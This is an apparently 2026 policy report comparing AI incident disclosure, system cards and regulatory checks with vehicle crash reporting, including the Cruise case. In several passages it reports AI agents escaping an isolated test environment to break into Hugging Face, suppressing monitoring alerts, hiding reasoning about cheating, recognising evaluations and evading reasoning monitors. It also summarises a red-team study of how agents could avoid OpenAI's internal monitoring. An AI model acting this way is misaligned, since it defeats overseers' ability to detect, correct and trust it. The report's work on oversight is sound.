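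Logs are the most revealing part of a report and the hardest to share. They can contain a user's private messages, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what belongs in a report from what a company should keep and provide to investigators on request. A sensible rule would put a short account of the sequence of events in the report and require the company to preserve the full log, as a carmaker might preserve a crashed car's data recorder.

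Even a full log may mislead an investigator. Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and in several of OpenAI's cases the model questioned in that text whether it had permission. But Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator should compare the written reasoning with the record of what the agent did, and ask how the developer had trained the model.

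Developers won't know all of this within 72 hours. Under the European Commission's template for high-risk systems, they first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the root cause to a final report. For general-purpose models, the code calls for further reports at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. This seems better than the American laws, which let a developer stop after its first short statement.

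The existing frameworks cover amount of use least thoroughly. The closest proposal, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, is to ask how often a harm occurs. Miles are an obvious unit for vehicles, but the best unit for AI systems depends on the harm. Conversations may suit a chatbot that gives bad advice, while tasks or hours of operation suit an agent. Tasks also differ in risk. One that gives an agent internet access and a password is more hazardous than one that gives it neither, so a single total would mislead, as would a total that combines miles driven on wet and dry roads.

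The share of use that the developer monitors matters just as much. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a month, monitors a fifth of them and finds 3 incidents. The next month it runs another million, monitors them all and finds 15. The count is five times as high, but the rate is 15 per million monitored tasks in both months. OpenAI widened its monitoring during 2026, so its published count could rise even if its models behave no worse.

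## Disclosing what an AI model can do

OpenAI's incident page covers what its models have already done. Developers also publish accounts of what a model can do, usually on the day they release it. These accounts are the AI industry's counterpart to the vehicle self-assessment, and California has required some of them since January 2026.

### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers publish a system card with an AI model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects including harmful requests, health advice, false statements, attempts to trick the model and dangerous capabilities. About 50 of its first 70 pages are about whether the model obeys restrictions and deals honestly with users, and whether monitors would catch it if it didn't.

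A company's safety framework covers all of its models. It lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will add when a model crosses one. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that, given "the right tools and access", Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model with that rating.

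The developer writes both documents, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Astra card includes some outside tests, by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, but these take up only about four of the first 70 pages.

Outsiders rarely have time to read a card before the model is in use. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, the same day it launched the model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A company may also have used a model internally for some time before releasing it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so the public had no card for it. OpenAI's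 recent cards include a section on internal deployment, but readers see it only once the model is released.

### From promises to duties

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Both promises were voluntary, with no fines for breaking them.

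*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research on 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration. Their record was weakest on securing model weights, where 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024.

In September 2024 California's governor asked a group of experts for advice on the most capable AI models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies should have to publish information about their systems and others should be able to check it independently. California enacted SB 53 a few months later.

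Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

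Under European law, officials receive much more of this information than the public does. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, and those that follow the code of practice also give it a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. Wan and colleagues explain that the main document providers must publish is a summary of the training data, and that under the code, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing other documentation.

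Both systems leave the difficult decisions to the company. A developer in California must have thresholds, but it decides where to set them. It must also summarise its tests, but the law does not specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass, and testers can make a model look weaker by giving it less time or fewer tools. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. Because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, a cautious lawyer might prefer vague wording in the framework, like BMW's "several seconds".

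### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, two days before OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Questions about numbers, verification, stated limits and updates exposed the weak points of the vehicle self-assessments, and they apply equally well to AI system cards.

Disclosures in this industry contain many numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the next version, reports a score of 74.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The Astra card also includes tests meant to be closer to real use than a benchmark can be. OpenAI measured false statements in cases that users had flagged and simulated its own staff's coding work to forecast how the model might misbehave. Waymo's self-assessments reported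 millions of test miles but did not forecast failures.

Checking is harder, especially for the results that matter most. Anyone can pay to use a released model and repeat a public test on it. But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the public gets Fable, whose safeguards block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. An ordinary researcher therefore can't repeat Anthropic's tests of how well the unrestricted model hacks. Outsiders depend on Anthropic, on the organisations it approves to use Mythos, and on evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tested the model.

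Even a score that anyone can reproduce may be a poor guide to capability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators can see public scores but cannot directly observe what a model can do or how satisfied its users are. The paper simulates a market in which developers learn what each benchmark rewards. Keeping a benchmark's questions private brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. Because the market was simulated, this result is only a hypothesis to test on real data.

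Both companies admit limits far more openly than any vehicle developer did. Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about its capability thresholds and raised its rating of alignment risk, the risk that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, to "low" after incidents. OpenAI devotes part of the Astra card to whether the model behaves differently when it thinks about how it is being tested. The problem seems to have grown since. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who follows these documents closely, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens much of the rest of the card, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use.

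Developers also correct their cards quickly. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview a day after publishing it in April, removing a quotation that had come from a different model and fixing its account of an outside group's findings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 had a change log within two days, with corrections to the charts and a revised description of one set of safeguards. Waymo's 2020 self-assessment, by contrast, still contains the two statistics that are a thousand times too large.

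When OpenAI changes a model, it publishes another document. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update of October 7, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, from October 26. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, brought the total to four in 11 weeks. These documents mostly report new tests of new versions. A reader who wants to know what Astra went on to do for its users has to look elsewhere, such as OpenAI's page of incidents, but even that page doesn't give the number of tasks Astra performed.

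The cards are far better evidence than the self-assessments because they include unflattering results and name tests that other people can discuss. Their basic weakness is that the company being evaluated chooses the tests and scores most of them. Critics can object publicly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's treatment of one risk from autonomous models and, in a heading, accuses the company of gaslighting its readers. But he can't require Anthropic to revise the card, and no American official has to approve it before release.

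### What two transparency indexes found

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the more forthcoming developers on risk, so their cards are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies. For the index, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers in 2025 and scored 13, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company made public. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time.

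The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Without IBM, the average would be 36. The results differ greatly by subject:

| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
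| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use the model | 0 |

High capability scores help sell a model, while Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's risks could invite lawsuits. The missing figures on overlap between test questions and training data are a serious gap, because a model that saw the questions during training may simply be remembering the answers.

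Companies reveal even less about what happens after release. On average they earned 25 percent of the points for usage data and 29 percent for impact, which includes who uses the model and in which products. The usage score may overstate how much they disclose, since the index can give credit to a company for explaining that its customers hold the data. Companies can disclose more, as Anthropic did when it published an analysis of a million conversations and of the economic tasks people use Claude for. Usage data of this kind is much closer than any test score to the mileage data that NHTSA lacks.

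The average transparency score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. The size of that fall is very weak evidence of how much transparency declined, because the researchers had replaced or changed most of the questions. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. The researchers had also made some questions stricter and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

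A total score is also an odd measure of safety. A company gets one point for disclosing the water it used in training and one point for publishing its risk tests, whether the results are reassuring or alarming. The index also gives two totals for Anthropic, 43 and 46. The individual rows are more useful than the ranking.

Developers disclose less about AI agents than about the models inside them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. They relied on public information and did not test the agents. They found nothing for 17 percent of all the facts and 56 percent of those on safety. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents and results of internal safety tests for only five. Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code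 and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

A company with a blank in that index may have run tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information on capabilities and little on safety. The pattern appears in both editions, but they used different criteria for choosing agents, so they can't be compared to calculate a rate of change.

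### Why a test result does not measure deployed risk

Almost all of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the makers of those models publish cards for them. A buyer who reads only the model's card may miss risks from the agent's tools, memory and permission to act, which Staufer and colleagues argue affect safety as much as the model does. For example, ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet browser continues on its own once it has started. Two agents that run on the same model could therefore have very different accidents.

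Sometimes no single company knows enough to write a complete system card. HubSpot, for example, sells a system that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the businesses can't inspect the underlying model.

Deployed risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system as people use it. Suppose a developer tests a model without safeguards and finds that it breaks into a typical company network in 20 percent of attempts. The developer releases the model in two forms, much as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. It gives 5,000 people at approved organisations an unrestricted version, and 10 million members of the public a version whose safeguards stop 99 percent of harmful requests. In each group, one user in 10,000 tries to attack somebody each month.

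| Form of release | Attackers per month | Chance that one attempt passes the safeguards | Chance of success after that | Expected break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved users, no safeguards | 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Public, with safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Public, and each attacker tries ten times | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | About 20 |
| The same, with better tools | 1,000 | 1% | 40% | About 39 |

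The first three rows have the same test result, but the expected number of break-ins varies by a factor of 200. The version with safeguards causes more harm than the one without because many more people use it. The third row counts attackers who succeed at least once and assumes that each attempt is independent, which overstates their success if the safeguards block the same request every time. Real approved users are probably also more honest than the public, and a break-in by an expert could do more damage. A regulator would need data on all of these factors, which the 20 percent figure in the system card does not provide.

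Anthropic has published one figure that could help outsiders estimate misuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that some of the requests that triggered them were harmless. Outsiders would also need the number of sessions and the share of false alarms to estimate attempted misuse. Estimating successful misuse would require knowing how many harmful requests the safeguards missed, which Anthropic itself may not know.

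Better tools, like those in the last row of the example, often raise risk after testing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers and users can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers, or putting it in a loop with tools and memory. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The smaller model would fall below both the Californian and European thresholds, so neither law's duties for the most powerful models would automatically apply to it, even though it had the same ability.

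### Does disclosure help attackers?

Disclosing that a model has a dangerous capability could help attackers. Someone who reads that Astra is "Critical" for cybersecurity learns which model is worth stealing or tricking. A card that described exactly which prompts had got past the safeguards would help them even more.

The objection is much stronger for methods than for ratings. Criminals would probably discover on their own that a leading model is good at hacking, while the owners of vulnerable systems might not prepare without a warning. Wan and colleagues make a similar case about the security of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies describe their protective measures in general terms, and they think this weakens security little or not at all. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

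A company can publish a summary and give a regulator the full version in confidence. The European code works roughly like this, because the AI Office receives the company's report on the model whether or not the public does. California's arrangement is weaker because the law doesn't routinely require a developer to send the state the full version of its published documents. A developer may remove material from those documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

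Confidential reports are useful only if the regulator has people who can understand them, and they do not help customers or researchers. Companies are also tempted to keep embarrassing information confidential. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold from the public whether its cars were within their design limits in two fatal crashes, and it is hard to see how a rival could use that information. A sensible rule would let a developer withhold the steps of an attack, but not the fact that its model can carry one out or how often the safeguards failed.

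### Has compulsion made a difference yet?

It is too early to tell whether mandatory disclosure of capabilities is more informative than voluntary disclosure. Wan and colleagues finished scoring in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing risk results by then, so the existence of their long cards in 2026 can't be attributed to the law.

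Companies that had signed all or part of the European code scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the code increased disclosure, since more open companies may be more willing to sign. Wan and colleagues doubt that it had done so yet, but they see signs that it influenced what companies disclosed. For example, Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the code, to its safety framework.

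The index's history may be the best evidence so far of what voluntary disclosure can achieve. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report, and 14 did. These companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points, although no law required it. A standard form and persistent requests evidently help a good deal. A year later only seven companies took part. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

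Mandatory disclosure should make the most difference to companies that would otherwise publish little, much as the crash reporting order mattered most for companies that did not want to publicize their crashes. Nine of the 13 companies did not publish risk tests at release in 2025. If a later edition of the index kept the same questions, changes among those nine, particularly the ones SB 53 covers, would be a much better test of mandatory disclosure than another long system card from OpenAI or Anthropic.

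## How a regulator checks what it is told

Even when reporting is mandatory, the company writes the report and can leave things out. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise filed a required crash report with NHTSA on time but left out the worst part of the crash.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

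Cruise and its parent GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate Cruise's dealings with officials, and Cruise later released the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). The firm found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators the day after the crash. The people giving the briefings planned to play a video of the whole crash instead of describing it. During the call with NHTSA the video kept cutting out, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 that afternoon and filed its crash report at 2:37.

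The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative ended when the car first stopped. A paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging wrote the draft, and the deputy general counsel had to approve it. Notes from that morning's preparation meeting record her view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly".

Three agencies learned the full story at different times:

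| Date in 2023 | NHTSA | California DMV | California Public Utilities Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3 | Receives the full video, and a report that omits the dragging | Sees a video that, by its account, ended at the first stop | Hears by phone that the car stopped immediately |
| October 11 | Receives a second report with the same omission | | Learns from the DMV that a longer video exists |
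| October 13 | Tells Cruise that it learned of the dragging from the video | Receives the full video | |
| October 16 | Opens an investigation | | |
| October 19 | | | Receives the full video |
| October 24 | | Suspends Cruise's permit | |
| November 3 | Receives the first report that mentions the dragging | | |

The video exposed the omission, and the agencies then told each other. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department learned of the dragging only from another agency, which a spokesperson identified to CalMatters (2023) as NHTSA. (Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had at least tried to show the DMV the full video, but couldn't determine for certain which version its staff had played.)

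The DMV suspended Cruise's permit because it considered the cars unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024).

In 2024, the Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, fined Cruise $112,500. This was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024). In September, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. In November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of supervision by federal prosecutors, who can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

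NHTSA's penalty was not lenient by the agency's own scale, though it looks small for a company of Cruise's size. If each of the two incomplete reports had counted as one violation a day until Cruise corrected it on November 3, the total at the daily maximum then in force would have been about $1.4 million. The suspension probably cost Cruise far more than all the fines together.

It is harder to say whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Ten months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The California Public Utilities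 Commission did not need to settle the question, because under the rule cited in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company can break the law by omitting essential facts, whatever it intended.

The mandate did not get NHTSA an honest narrative, but it made the omission an offence. Lying to a federal agency is a crime even in a voluntary document, but it is much harder to punish a company for leaving something out of a document it never had to write.

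The offence also gave NHTSA leverage to get better data. Under the consent order, Cruise had to report its fleet size and mileage every 90 days, broken down by postal code, along with software updates, known traffic violations and the benchmarks it used to judge its own safety. NHTSA has declined to require much of this information from other companies.

Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The company found those gaps by rereading its own files under pressure, and a regulator cannot count on that happening.

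### What NHTSA can compare a report with

A crash on a public road usually leaves evidence that the company doesn't control. In San Francisco, firefighters found the woman pinned under the car, and police had a copy of a short video that night. NHTSA uses police reports, news stories and complaints to look for missing crash reports. Two of the four incidents in its Cruise investigation were known only from social media. Anyone can also petition the agency to investigate, as happened with Tesla's robotaxis and school zones.

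If something looks wrong, NHTSA can demand more documents, as it did from Avride, and inspect vehicles. It doesn't have to wait for a crash. It opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla put the first ones into commercial service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the technical data behind Tesla's claim that the cars meet federal standards, including how far that claim depended on deciding that some standards didn't apply. An AI regulator with the same power could ask for the raw results behind a system card on the day a developer published it.

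Some commenters on the crash reporting order wanted independent verification of every report, but NHTSA refused in May 2026. It said verification would add delay and burden, and that crash reports are only one of its sources of information. It also said some of the proposals, such as real-time checks by third parties, amounted to design standards and did not belong in a reporting scheme.

Checks made before a company files could cause delay, but NHTSA could audit a random sample of reports afterwards. If it compared 1 percent of the 9,574 reports it expects each year with the vehicles' stored data, it would check about 96. If 5 percent of all reports omitted something important, the chance of finding no omission in the sample would be 0.95^96, or less than 1 percent. The audit would measure how accurate the reports are in general but would probably miss a single grave omission like Cruise's,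 so NHTSA would do better to ask for the video in every crash that kills someone or puts them in hospital.

Screening and audits both need staff. NHTSA expects to spend 6,582 hours a year screening crash reports, which is the work of about three full-time employees. If each of the 96 audits took 20 hours, which is a guess, they would require almost one more. The screening estimate doesn't include the investigators who follow up serious cases, or show how many of the agency's staff understand driving software. Without enough people who do, NHTSA would have to accept a company's own explanation of a failure.

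### Who else sees an AI incident?

Some of NHTSA's sources have counterparts for AI, but most of them are weaker:

| How NHTSA can check | Closest counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police and hospital records | The victim's own security logs | The victim may not notice |
| Complaints from owners and passengers | Complaints from users | A user seldom knows which model or update was at fault |
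| News stories and bystanders' videos | Journalists and outside researchers | They can't see inside a company |
| Demands for vehicle data | Demands for an agent's logs | Few regulators have this power, and the developer may not have kept the logs |
| Inspection of a vehicle | Tests of the model itself | The developer may have changed it since |

Hugging Face could detect a break-in at its own company, but when an agent tampers with its developer's monitoring, there may be no outside victim, and the developer may be the only one able to notice.

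Even the developer depends on its monitors. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers: fast filters check what goes into and comes out of a model, slower classifiers review whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically search the stored logs. All of these belong to the company under scrutiny. The researchers also warn that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to reconstruct what happened.

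A regulator needs the logs for the same reason that NHTSA needed Cruise's video. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it never showed it all the error messages. Without the logs, this looks the same as an agent that saw the messages and ignored them.

### What AI regulators can demand

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can fine a provider for refusing access to the model or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An AI company that gave such answers would therefore risk a penalty,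 as Cruise did.

The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It has been able to use these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it's too early to judge how well it uses them. Its success will depend largely on whether it can recruit staff or appoint experts who know what to ask for. It could receive millions of pages if it asks for "all relevant logs", or nothing useful if it asks for the wrong ones.

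In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and fires, receives incident reports under SB 53. The law gives the office no specific power to inspect a developer or seize its logs, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. If the office finds a report suspicious, it must therefore persuade the attorney general to investigate.

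This arrangement could work, since the attorney general has experienced litigators and can issue subpoenas. But the attorney general is most likely to act after a scandal. The Office of Emergency Services would be better placed to notice a small inconsistency between two reports, if it had staff who could recognise one and the authority to ask the developer about it.

### Employees who speak up

More than 100 people at Cruise knew what the crash report should have contained. Employees may be the only independent source on an AI incident that nobody outside the company saw.

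SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

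The special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. That may not help much if the incident is alarming but falls outside the narrow legal definition. Contractors, like the one who photographed the trail of blood at the Cruise crash, are in an even weaker position.

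The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. The Commission also runs a channel for anonymous reports to the AI Office.

Under American vehicle law, the government may also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Someone who had told NHTSA about the omission in Cruise's report might have qualified for $150,000 to $450,000. SB 53 offers no reward, although an AI researcher who speaks up may be giving up a career worth far more than that.

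### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In 2026, American officials began to check AI developers' accounts by using consumer protection law, which long predates any AI statute. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an inquiry into possible violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

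The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can compare a company's public promises about safety with its internal documents. Nobody could make that comparison from a system card alone. An inquiry does not establish wrongdoing, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

California's attorney general went further, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and suing it on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had published only 27.

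If that is right, the public record contained about a third of the incidents the company knew of. The true gap may be smaller, because OpenAI sometimes combines several events in one published entry and the state may count them separately. It may also be larger, because OpenAI can acknowledge only the incidents it has found. In less than seven weeks, a subpoena produced a total that outsiders could not have worked out from OpenAI's incident page.

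Xinhua lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but not a failure to report under SB 53. That fits the doubt about whether the state's definition covers the Hugging Face break-in. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or so unpublished incidents, the penalties would total about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted one for each misled customer, they could be enormous.

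*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. It has a point, at least about incentives. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less, because the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research report on how hard capable models are to supervise.

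Using deception law as the main check has a drawback, because officials have to compare a company's statements with the facts, and a company that makes few statements gives them little to compare. Requiring all companies to report the same events on the same form would put those that say little in the same position as those that say a lot. California could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and completely. Federal prosecutors gave Cruise similar credit for its later cooperation.

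### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
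|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Access within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Under these terms, METR seems to have more freedom than Anthropic's other evaluators, who get less access and more limited rights to publish. How much more depends on what counts as a "narrow" redaction or as confidential information. Tesla's redacted crash reports show that such terms can be interpreted broadly. An evaluator could limit the problem by stating in its report how much the company removed and whether the missing text affected the conclusions.

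Evaluators with this kind of access can find things that no incident report would contain. Before OpenAI announced the new arrangement, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid that system. It also reports that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. NHTSA has no comparable access to a carmaker's software before something goes wrong.

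The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. A bank examiner works for a public authority. The bank cannot choose the examiner, limit the examination to an agreed scope or end it, and the authority can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only publish and persuade. It works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and a company that invites no one avoids this kind of scrutiny.

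Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if the companies they assess pay them or buy other services from them. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should stand aside. An evaluator may also worry about losing access if it writes a harsh report. A law could reduce that worry by requiring every large developer to give an evaluator access and letting a regulator, not the developer, decide when the work ends.

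### Systems that never leave the company

NHTSA's crash reporting order applies only to crashes on publicly accessible roads. A company need not report that a prototype hit a barrier on a private test track, which is reasonable because the track's fence protects everyone else. AI developers also try to contain the models they test, but the models that broke into Hugging Face got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

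Public incident data are weakest for unreleased models. If only the developer's staff use a model, there are no customers to complain, and news databases won't record it unless it harms somebody else. European law may not apply to it, and California's high threshold excludes most testing failures. California also receives summaries of internal risk, but these describe what developers have assessed rather than everything that has happened.

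The 80 or more incidents in California's complaint all happened during testing, and it took a subpoena to reveal how many there were. That total may be too low. If OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs in the summer of 2026, an agent could have misbehaved in one of them without anyone, including OpenAI, counting it. An employee might have noticed by chance, and an evaluator with enough access could have pointed out, as METR did, that nobody was monitoring the runs.
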